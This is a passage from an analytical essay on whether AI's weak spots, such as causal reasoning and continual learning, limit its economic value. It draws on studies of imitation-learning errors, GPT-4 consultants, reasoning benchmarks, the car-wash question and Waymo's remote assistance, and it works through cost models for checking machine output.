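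Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to how the earlier study represented positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin a random starting code, so the codes for nearby positions were unrelated at first. The network never fully learned which positions were close together, and it could hardly work out gravity without distances. Liu and colleagues represented positions as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors.

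What the network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, it encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's account of orbits. With only two, it encoded the force, as in Newton's. The ellipse version was less sensitive to noise and made better predictions over long periods, so the system with the shallower understanding was the better tool for predicting orbits. The researchers speculate that only the force version could handle situations far outside its training data.

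### Systems that learn from their own mistakes, wrongly

The examples so far are mainly about prediction. A system that acts on its predictions can go wrong in another way, which *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes with a simple puzzle. Ramani and Wang cite this case when they list causal models among the abilities AI lacks.

There are two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize, and a model learns from recordings of the expert. In the recordings, whichever box gets opened contains the prize. Now the model has to choose a box itself, and nobody tells it where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as one more entry in the recordings, it will calculate

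P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1

and predict a prize with certainty. The correct probability is one half, since a random choice contains no information about what is in the box. To get the right answer, the model has to calculate

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½.

The "do" marks an action the system itself imposed. The system can treat an expert's choice as evidence of what the expert knew, but its own choice is evidence only of its own behavior.

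The mistake can grow with repetition. In another of Ortega and colleagues' examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitates the expert and treats its own plays as if the expert had made them. Every time it plays a machine, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best one, compared with any other, by 0.6/0.1, or six. If the machine pays nothing, it multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75, or one third, so even a losing play doubles the odds. In one run of 20 rounds, the model played the same wrong machine 19 times and won only five rounds. It settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs, but with the correct calculation it came to favor the best machine in all three.

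An office could run into the same problem. Suppose experienced adjusters approve a claim only after phoning the garage, but the files don't record the calls. A system trained on those files would learn that approved claims are sound. If it approved a claim without any call, it could use its own approval as evidence that the claim was sound and waive the inspection.

This problem arises only when the people being imitated knew something that the system can't observe. Ortega and colleagues note that the effect should be negligible if the system can observe enough about the situation, as it could if the garage's answer were in the file. They also show that developers can train a system to make the distinction correctly if an expert demonstrates during training what he would have done at each step. Recordings alone are not enough in general. Reinforcement learning normally avoids the error, because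 its standard methods treat actions as choices made from outside the model of the world.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that systems can learn even from recordings how to discover causes by experimenting, and can then do so when they are able to act, particularly if the training data include explanations. According to the paper, training through action is still likely to produce more robust strategies in general.

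### When the ability becomes unavoidable

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves mathematically that any system that stays close to the best possible performance across a large enough set of changed conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of its domain. The better it performs, the more accurate the model has to be. Tasks that require such performance therefore require causal understanding, if understanding is judged by results.

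The proof applies only where a system has to handle a wide range of changes. Many tasks don't require that, and others require it so rarely that a firm could tolerate the failures. A small calculation can illustrate how much these rare failures matter.

Suppose an insurer's system handles 100,000 claims a year. Of these, 99.5% are ordinary, and the system gets 1% of them wrong. The other 0.5% are unusual, perhaps a fire that broke out halfway through a house move, and it gets 60% of those wrong. The figures are invented. The overall failure rate is

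99.5% × 1% + 0.5% × 60% = 0.995% + 0.3% ≈ 1.3%,

or 1,295 claims. If the system were as good at unusual claims as at ordinary ones, it would still fail on 1,000. Its weakness on unusual claims therefore accounts for 295 failures, less than a quarter of the total. A clerk who got 2% of ordinary claims and 10% of unusual ones wrong would make about 2,040 mistakes, so the insurer might reasonably prefer the system even though it is six times worse than the clerk on unusual claims.

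At the same rates, a system in a hospital pharmacy, where the unusual cases are patients taking rare combinations of drugs, would still be right 98.7% of the time. But it would get 300 of the 500 unusual prescriptions wrong, and some of those errors could kill somebody. A fatal error can't be corrected later, the way an insurer can reopen a claim and pay the customer what it owes, so no hospital should use the system unless human checkers could catch nearly all of these errors.

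Unusual cases also tend to arrive together. After a hurricane or a change in the law, the share of unusual claims might rise from 0.5% to 10%, and the failure rate would then rise to

90% × 1% + 10% × 60% = 6.9%.

The system would be no worse than before, but the conditions would have changed. The insurer might not anticipate the problem, because a trial on 1,000 typical claims would include only about five unusual ones. That is too few to reliably reveal a 60% failure rate on unusual claims, and the overall score would look excellent.

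For a single task, the average loss caused by the missing ability is roughly

share of unusual cases × extra failure rate on them × cost of each failure.

The missing ability therefore matters in proportion to how often conditions change and how much harm a failure does. With the original figures, the first two terms multiply to about 0.3% (0.5% × 59%). If a mishandled claim costs the insurer $50 to put right, the missing ability costs it about 15 cents per claim. If a wrong prescription does $100,000 worth of harm on average, the missing ability does the pharmacy's patients about $295 worth of harm per prescription.

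## Do AI's weak spots match the abilities it is said to lack?

An employer can work out what a missing ability will cost her only if she can predict which cases the system will get wrong. Critics who say AI lacks a particular ability offer her a way to do this. If a system lacks causal reasoning altogether, it should fail at every task that needs it, whether that is diagnosing a faulty pump or planning a delivery round. If it has the ability in some settings and not in others, its failures should be scattered, and she could not use the ability to predict which jobs are safe from automation. The evidence here is again about single tasks, not about any of the three levels of impact.

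### Consultants with and without GPT-4

For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested in 2023 how OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable model available, affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly divided the consultants into three groups. One worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and the third had GPT-4 and a short course in how to use it.

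About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as listing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The other half advised a fictional chief executive on which of her company's brands had the most potential for growth. They worked from a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed what its figures meant.

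| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |

GPT-4 raised the quality of the consultants' work on the shoe tasks by 32% on average and their speed by about 25%. On the brand case it made them more likely to be wrong, but their recommendations still got higher marks for coherence than those written without AI, which would have made the errors harder for a client to notice.

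The researchers designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would fail without guidance, and tested it beforehand to make sure. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 can succeed at one task and fail at another that people find about equally hard, a pattern Dell'Acqua and colleagues call a "jagged technological frontier". It doesn't show how much consulting work AI would fail at, especially with today's models. It also doesn't identify a missing ability. GPT-4 may have lacked a good model of the business, or it may have given a tidy spreadsheet too much weight relative to a remark in an interview.

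### Jagged intelligence

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, called this general pattern "jagged intelligence" in 2024. According to The Indian Express, he contrasted it with the human brain, in which many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving improve together from birth to adulthood. A job interviewer who sees an applicant solve a hard equation can therefore assume that she can also read a timetable, but the same assumption about an AI system may be wrong.

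Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, traced much of the unevenness to training. Developers had begun to give models huge numbers of problems whose answers software can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and to reinforce whatever methods worked. Models became much better at these and closely related subjects. On this account, the best guide to a model's weak spots is whether a computer can easily check the answers, and whether the task needs causal reasoning matters less. Finding a bug in a program takes a good deal of causal reasoning, since the programmer has to work out what changing a line would do, yet programming is one of the things models do best.

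In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI systems on ten broad abilities from a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. Each ability was worth up to ten points, so a system that matched a well-educated adult on all of them would score 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
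| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

One of the four named deficits, continual learning, appears clearly in this profile. It requires storing long-term memories, and both models scored zero at that, so Patel's complaint about his podcast tools describes a real and general gap. The profile has no separate row for causal reasoning, world models or grounding. The closest row to the first two is probably on-the-spot reasoning, where the score rose from 0 to 7 out of 10 in about two years. The total is a poor measure of economic value because the equal weights are a convention, and a model loses ten points for its missing memory whether or not a particular job requires memory.

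### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models have filled in some of the gaps. One example is Tier 4, the research-level top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when it opened in July 2025. OpenAI (2026) reports in *GPT‑6 Astra* that its new model scored 98%. These problems require long chains of reasoning, but their answers can be checked, so Karpathy's explanation would predict a spike here.

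ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of the named deficits. Chollet and the nonprofit ARC Prize released it in March 2026 to measure how well AI copes with something new. The ARC Prize *Leaderboard* page describes the first two versions as tests of passive reasoning, whereas the third puts the system into unfamiliar interactive environments. These resemble small video games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules by acting. Average untrained people can solve all of them, but no leading AI system had mastered any when the test was released.

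Half a year later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because they came from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

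Only Astra's lower score, 62.7%, allows a fair comparison with earlier models. The Next Web points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played in the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the increase is smaller but still very large.

With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness, far above its best result in the first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for Sol. Much of the models' difficulty apparently came from failing to carry forward what they had already worked out, rather than from an inability to work out the rules, and ordinary software could largely fix this.

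ARC Prize also observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for them. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. This is hard to reconcile with a general inability to build world models. It is weaker evidence that AI can model a workplace, because a small game responds immediately to every move, while the effects of a firm's decision may take months to appear.

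### Walking to the repair shop

While models were improving at research mathematics, many gave the wrong answer to a simple question about an errand. Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away. When he asked whether he should walk or drive, they told him to walk.

A version about a car wash spread online in February 2026. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models always chose to drive and 33 never did. Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells tools meant to improve such answers, but it published the full data. It also had 10,000 people answer the same question, and only 71.5% said "drive".

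Later models still failed on questions of this type. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, on everyday questions written so that an obvious attraction, such as a short distance, conflicts with an unstated condition. The models averaged 61.5% when the condition was that an object had to be brought along, as with the car. They averaged between 82% and 93% on other kinds of question, such as one in which a cheap copy shop cannot certify a document.

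Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) included some newer models in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* and got worse results. Each of their 1,145 questions describes an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, and adds figures that make it look like a calculation problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, rejecting 54.8% of the plans, and GPT-5.5 rejected 45.5%. But the team repeatedly rewrote the questions and kept versions that a strong model got wrong, so these scores do not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Neither team tested GPT-6 Astra.

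These failures don't seem to come from ignorance about cars. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times, and it was wrong every time. When he told it to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action, it was right 85% of the time. Describing the car and where it was parked raised the score to only 30%.

The remedy worked much less well in long prompts, though. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when the same instruction was used on its own, but only between 0% and 30% of the time when it was placed inside the kind of long prompt that companies use in real products.

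Wu and colleagues likewise found that models often stated the relevant fact correctly once the distracting task was removed. They tested this mainly on answers where the model had noticed the problem but gone along with the plan anyway, so the result may not hold for questions where the model noticed nothing. Such answers were common, though. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, gave them on 44% of the questions.

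### A general lack or a patchy one

Li and colleagues measured how much the unstated condition affects a model's choice by varying the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. They tested seven models whose inner probabilities they could read. For comparison, they asked the same models about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A model that treated the car as necessary would choose to drive to the car wash at any distance.

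None of them did this. Their preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way on both trips, and the need for the car only shifted it by a roughly constant amount. For six of the seven, that shift was too small to make them choose driving at short distances, and they switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh chose correctly, but mainly because its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 meters away.

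A right answer can therefore conceal the same weakness as a wrong one. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ in a single fact, for example by replacing a couch with a lamp that a person could carry. In one version of each pair the unstated condition applies, and in the other it doesn't. They then calculated

selectivity = share choosing the cautious option when the condition applies − share choosing it when it doesn't.

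A model that ignores the condition scores 0, even if it gets every car wash question right by always choosing to drive. A perfect model scores 1. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the condition applied, but it also took the cautious option 18% of the time when it didn't need to, so its selectivity was 0.82. The ten models tested ranged from 0.41 to 0.88. The people who had rated the questions scored 0.87, although that figure is somewhat inflated because their ratings were also used to choose which questions to keep.

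In everyday reasoning of this kind, the models seem to lack the ability to see what a plan requires only in some cases, and those cases follow some pattern. If the models generally lacked this ability, their selectivity should have been close to zero. It was far above that, and the best model did about as well as people. The failures don't look random either, because the models did much worse when an object had to come along and when the distracting cue was stronger. The pattern depends on how the question directs the model's attention, which a list of abilities would not have predicted.

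A critic could reply that a machine with an enormous memory and no causal reasoning would also fail at some tasks and not others, like the taxi network that handled everything except detours. This is a fair objection to the claim that good answers prove understanding, but it doesn't support the critic's economic forecast. If memory can produce the right result in many tasks that people solve by causal reasoning, then knowing that a machine lacks causal reasoning isn't enough to predict which tasks will stay with people.

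The test also has weaknesses that affect both sides. Karpathy wrote in his review that he had lost trust in benchmarks because developers can train for a test with checkable answers. They can build practice problems similar to those in the test without seeing the test itself. A high score may then reflect a new narrow skill rather than a broader ability. This could explain part of Astra's progress on ARC-AGI-3, since anyone can build practice games like the published samples. Li and colleagues similarly warn that models may have improved on the car wash question because it became famous.

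Collections of failures have the opposite bias. Wu and colleagues selected questions that models got wrong, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed a case that GPT-4 would fail. So famous benchmarks probably overstate how broadly capable AI is, and famous blunders understate it. A random sample of ordinary work would avoid both problems, and evaluations based on whole work assignments come closer to such a sample.

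### The cost of not knowing where the gaps are

Jaggedness can reduce the value of AI even to a user whose work rarely needs the missing ability, because she can't tell in advance which tasks the AI will do badly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge whose pylons are the tasks an AI model has mastered and whose planks are its guesses about everything else. Longer planks sag more, meaning that the guesses are less reliable where the mastered tasks are further apart.

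Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but somebody who crosses the bridge spends only 20% of her walk on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average span under her feet is

20% × 2 m + 80% × 8 m = 6.8 m.

If she considers anything above 6 meters unsafe, she should stay off the bridge, although an engineer who averaged the spans would tell her it was fine. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

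In the full model, Gans places the mastered tasks at random along a line, with an average density of λ. The average gap between them is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls into a gap that is 2/λ long on average. The expected error doubles as well, from 1/(6λ) to 1/(3λ). A user gains

1 − error / q

from each task she hands over, where q is the amount of error at which using AI stops being worthwhile. It is low when mistakes are costly or hard to catch. She gains nothing when she does the task without AI.

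A user for whom q = 1/(4λ) would expect to gain about 0.33 per task if she calculated from the average gap. She would actually lose about 0.33 per task if she handed over everything, so she should reject the tool. But if she could see how reliable the same model was on each task and handed over only those where the expected error was below q, her average gain would be about 0.26 by Gans's formula.

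The doubling assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the line and that the published average gives every gap equal weight. Tasks that users do often are probably also more common in the training data, so users may meet the gaps less often than Gans's model implies. And a benchmark that sampled tasks as users encounter them would measure the higher error correctly. But an accurate average would only help a user decide whether to adopt the tool. She still wouldn't know which tasks to keep for herself.

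Better models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. If a developer doubles the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 meters and the walker's average falls to 3.4 meters, well within her limit. She still spends 80% of her time on the longer spans, so failures become rarer but remain just as unevenly distributed. This could explain why users still encounter absurd mistakes while benchmark scores climb.

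Users can learn from experience where a model is reliable, but Gans calculates that they will learn slowly if their tasks vary widely. The consultants' short course did not replace this experience. Those who took it did slightly better on the shoe tasks than those who had GPT-4 alone, but they were right less often on the brand case. Whenever a new model replaces the old one, users have to relearn some of what they knew about where it is unreliable.

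## Can people, tools or redesigned work supply what the machine lacks?

An employer who can't predict which tasks a machine will get wrong can still use it if somebody or something else prevents the mistakes or catches them in time. A pharmacy whose software gets rare drug combinations wrong can still dispense safely if a pharmacist reads every prescription that contains one. Safe dispensing still requires the ability to judge those combinations, but the pharmacist supplies it instead of the software.

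Firms can compensate for what AI lacks by keeping people to handle exceptions, running the output through an outside checker, or redesigning the work so that hard cases seldom come up. If these arrangements were cheap enough in many occupations, AI could reach level 1 or even level 2 without the abilities critics say it lacks. Level 3 would also require the human part of the work to keep up as the machines' output grows.

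### Driverless taxis

Self-driving cars, the standard example of a long tail, now carry paying passengers, but only with a lot of help. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It was providing 500,000 trips a week in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

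Much of the help comes from limiting where the cars drive. They use only urban roads that have a detailed map (Quartz, 2026). The map gives the software the positions of lanes and signals, so it only has to work out what has changed and what other people on the road will do. Waymo expands its service areas in stages, and in October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles across five cities (Lambert, 2026).

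Waymo can also keep its cars away from conditions that its software handles badly, without improving the software. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road and slowed down, but still drove into it. The company had no permanent fix, so it barred its cars from more of the situations where they might meet a flooded high-speed road, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

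People handle some of the remaining exceptions. When the software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a remote agent, who might suggest a path around an obstacle. The agent cannot steer, and the software can reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars that drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. The agents' working time per ride was therefore about

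70 × 168 hours × 60 minutes / 400,000 ≈ 1.8 minutes.

At an average of 15 miles an hour, human drivers would need roughly 267,000 hours a week to cover the same distance. The agents worked fewer than 12,000, or about 4% of that. Their hours don't include the work of the staff Waymo also needs to maintain the cars and deal with collisions.

Seven companies, including Waymo, declined to tell Senator Edward Markey how often their cars need remote help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). But California's regulator publishes a count of Waymo's stops with remote assistance. There were 161,824 from July to September, or about 4 per 100 rides, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter. Waymo told Markey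 that better software had materially reduced requests per mile over time. Two quarters are too short a period to refute that, but the rate did not fall between them.

### When remote help works

A remote agent can supply the missing judgment only if the software detects a problem and the car can safely wait for an answer. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the trucking company Aurora designs its trucks to pull off the freeway if nobody responds. Waymo says in a letter published with Aurora's that remote help isn't meant for avoiding collisions, and that its software resolves most requests for help before an agent answers. The companies all claim that their cars would not follow dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

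The requests must also be spread out over time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day. The software can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks an agent to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that some cars waited too long and added to the congestion, according to Waymo's own *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, adds that some of the cars blocked one another. Staff might have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard if agents deal with each car separately. A small team can handle rare exceptions on an ordinary day, but a firm that staffs for the average day will have too few agents when one event causes thousands of exceptions.

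### How safe the taxis are, and where they fail

Researchers have compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in several ways. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two studies by Kusano and colleagues, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the larger study, and Waymo's summary breaks down that study's results by type of crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of another study, which used insurance claims. The latest figures come from Waymo itself and cover the period up to June 2026.

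| Miles driven | What the researchers counted | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to the police | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with a reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for bodily injury | 92% |
| 56.7 million | Injury crashes at intersections | 96% |
| 56.7 million | Injury crashes involving pedestrians | 92% |
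| 270 million | All injury crashes | 82% |
| 270 million | Crashes with serious injuries or worse | 95% |

Waymo's staff produced much of this evidence, though independent reviewers have examined some of it and the company must report crashes to the federal government. The insurance result is particularly useful because the cars did almost as well against recent human-driven models with modern driver assistance, with 86% and 90% fewer claims. These results reflect the software working with maps, chosen areas and remote staff, so they don't show how safe it would be on its own in an unfamiliar town. Waymo's safety hub also compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, not freeways.

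The arrangement has worked worst on freeways. Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones. It changed its software and resumed the rides at the end of July. On November 5, three cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The company responded by suspending freeway rides everywhere, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo had also recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed school buses with flashing red lights, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

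A construction zone makes a car's map wrong, much as a detour took the simulated Manhattan taxis off the routes they had learned. Remote agents are of little use if the software doesn't detect the closure, because it then sends them no request for help. Waymo says its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, so they must usually get through without trouble. The failures are still good evidence that the cars lack an adequate world model.

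The taxi service can still operate without freeways. According to Hubbard's figures, California rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to about 288,000 in July and August, when freeways were closed or only partly reopened, then rose to 357,000 in September. Even at the low point, Waymo provided about four fifths as many rides as in September, and weak summer demand may account for part of the gap. Most of the taxi business doesn't require the ability this software lacks, which is driving safely through a freeway closure. It is unknown whether a similar arrangement would be profitable on thinly used rural roads, since somebody would have to map them for far fewer passengers.

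### Tests and proof checkers

Remote agents depend on the software to flag its own problems, but an outside checker can examine the output whether or not the software has flagged any. This helps most when checking a result is much easier than producing it. For example, finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anybody can confirm that 83 × 97 is right.

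Programming has many checks like this. A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. If a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, its programmers can test orders of $49.99, $50 and $80 in a fraction of a second, and repeat the tests after every change. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the program, or on how well the writer understood shops. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If nobody included a customer who orders $60 of goods and returns half, the program may mishandle her return and still pass.

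Mathematicians can use a stricter tool, a proof checker such as Lean. Somebody writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof then covers every case the theorem describes, including those nobody has imagined. But the program can't confirm that the formal theorem matches what the mathematician meant. In Lean, for instance, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. An author who forgets this can write a valid proof of a theorem they didn't intend. A person therefore still has to read the theorem's statement, but it may be only one line long even when the proof runs to thousands.

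With a cheap and accurate check, even an unreliable machine can be useful. Suppose a model finds a correct proof on only one attempt in ten, at $1 an attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%,

and the checker will pick out the correct proof. On average the model would need ten attempts, which would cost $10. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so it would need more.

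Code and mathematics are unusually easy to check automatically, and the same checks also let developers train models on huge numbers of problems, as Karpathy pointed out. Progress in these fields is therefore a poor guide to work such as planning a merger, which has no test that a firm can run overnight.

### What checking has to cost

Suppose a task costs $40 when a person does it and $1 when a machine does it, but the machine gets 5% of tasks wrong. To keep the comparison simple, assume that the person makes no mistakes. The average cost of using the machine is then

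machine + check + share of errors caught × cost of redoing + share of errors missed × loss per error.

Without a check, if an error costs $300, the total is $1 + 5% × $300 = $16. If an error costs $3,000, the total is $1 + 5% × $3,000 = $151, and the firm should keep using people. The machine is worth using unchecked if an error costs less than $780.

A $10 check that catches 90% of errors changes this. The firm redoes 4.5% of the tasks by hand and misses errors in 0.5%, so with $3,000 errors the total is

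$1 + $10 + 4.5% × $40 + 0.5% × $3,000 = $27.80.

The table includes a case where checking a task takes as much effort as doing it, which happens when a reviewer has to solve the whole problem again.

| | Error costs $300 | Error costs $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Person does the task | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| Machine, no check | $16.00 | $151.00 |
| Machine and $10 check | $14.30 | $27.80 |
| Machine and $40 check | $44.30 | $57.80 |

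If each check costs $40, the machine no longer saves money. Even with a perfect check, the total would be $43 per task, because the firm would pay a person to check every task and then pay again to redo the wrong ones. The firm must then either use the machine without checks or not use it at all. It should use the machine if each error costs $300 and keep using people if each costs $3,000. If errors cost $3,000 and a check catches 90% of them, the machine saves money only if each check costs less than $22.20.

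People also make mistakes, which favors the machine. If a person got 1% of tasks wrong and each error cost $3,000, doing the work by hand would cost an average of $70 per task. Using the machine, with the $40 check and an occasional human redo, would cost about $59, so even that check would be worth buying.

The other two substitutes can be cheaper than checking everything. If the machine could reliably flag a tenth of its tasks that included all its errors, the firm could give those to a person and pay only $1 + 10% × $40 = $5 per task. If the firm instead redesigned its forms so that the error rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, the machine would cost $16 per task without any checking, even if each error cost $3,000, plus the cost of the redesign. Driverless taxis combine both methods, which is partly why they need so little human time per ride.

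### Does human checking become the final limit?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the scarce resource will be people who can check what machines produce. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time, experience, and how long a mistake takes to show. Machines will therefore be able to do a growing amount of work that people can't afford to check.

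| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the runaway risk zone, a firm that deploys unchecked machines keeps the gains while other people bear much of the harm, so competition pushes firms to deploy too much. Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of people who can check the machines' work well to shrink at the same time. Experts developed their judgment by doing routine work as juniors, and firms are automating that work. Experts also write down what they know, and their notes become training data for the systems that replace them.

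Catalini and colleagues expect AI to acquire continual learning and world models, but they think human checking would still limit growth. If they are right, an economy could fall short of level 3 even after AI had gained every ability on the critics' list. This is a different claim from the necessity premise, which says that transformative impact requires those abilities.

In the example of the $40 task with a $10 check, the human work of checking and redoing still costs $11.80 per task, so one person could handle about 3.4 times as many tasks as before. That limit would hold even if the machine were free. This would be an enormous one-time gain for an office, but further growth would require cheaper checks or fewer errors.

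However, the limit is this tight only if people have to check every output. Regulators and insurers look at Waymo's crashes and claims over millions of miles rather than reviewing each ride, so they don't need more staff for every additional mile. An office could similarly check a random sample of outputs. If careful reviewers found no errors in 3,000 outputs, the firm could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.1%. At that rate, errors costing $3,000 each would add at most $3 to the average cost of a task. At $10 a check, the sample would cost $30,000, or three cents per task over a million tasks.

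Sampling also has weaknesses. The estimate holds only while the work and the machine stay the same, so a new model or a change in the law would require a new sample. Rare disasters may not appear in the sample. Regulators had little warning from Waymo's excellent record on city streets that its cars would have trouble with freeway construction.

### Machines that check machines

Firms could also have one AI system check another. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because systems trained on similar material tend to have the same blind spots. Wunderlich's test supports their warning, since most of the models never got the car wash question right and a majority vote among them would have been wrong.

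Shared blind spots can raise costs considerably. Suppose an AI checker costs $1 per task and each missed error costs $3,000. If the checker catches 90% of errors, the total cost per task is $18.80, less than with the human checker. If shared blind spots reduce the share it catches to 40%, the total is $92.80, and the firm would be better off having people do the work. Adding more checkers of the same kind wouldn't help much, because they would tend to miss the same errors.

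Machine checkers can still be useful despite shared blind spots. Tests and proof checkers apply fixed rules, so they don't share a language model's habits, although an AI that writes its own tests can build its misunderstanding into them. Even the same model may catch its mistake if it gets a different question, since Jo's change of instructions corrected most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers about the car wash. A firm can test its AI checker by having people review a sample of the outputs it approved. Human checking then limits how fast firms can safely adopt new systems more than it limits how much work those systems can do afterwards.

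People, tools or redesigned work are least likely to supply what the machine lacks where even a careful person can't easily tell whether an output is right. To confirm that a summary of a 400-page file leaves out nothing important, a lawyer may have to read all 400 pages. A plan to enter a new market may take years to prove wrong, and by then the firm won't know whether the plan or the economy was at fault. A speech for a retirement party can be accurate and well written and still offend the family, for reasons nobody thought to put in the instructions. Polished writing makes checking harder still, as with the consultants who used GPT-4 and gave wrong advice in more coherent prose. Firms can accept errors in such work when they do little harm, as people do when they read a machine-translated menu. If errors could do serious harm, people will probably keep the work, or at least the final decision,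 until machines have a record long enough to trust.

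## Do good results on single tasks add up to finished work?

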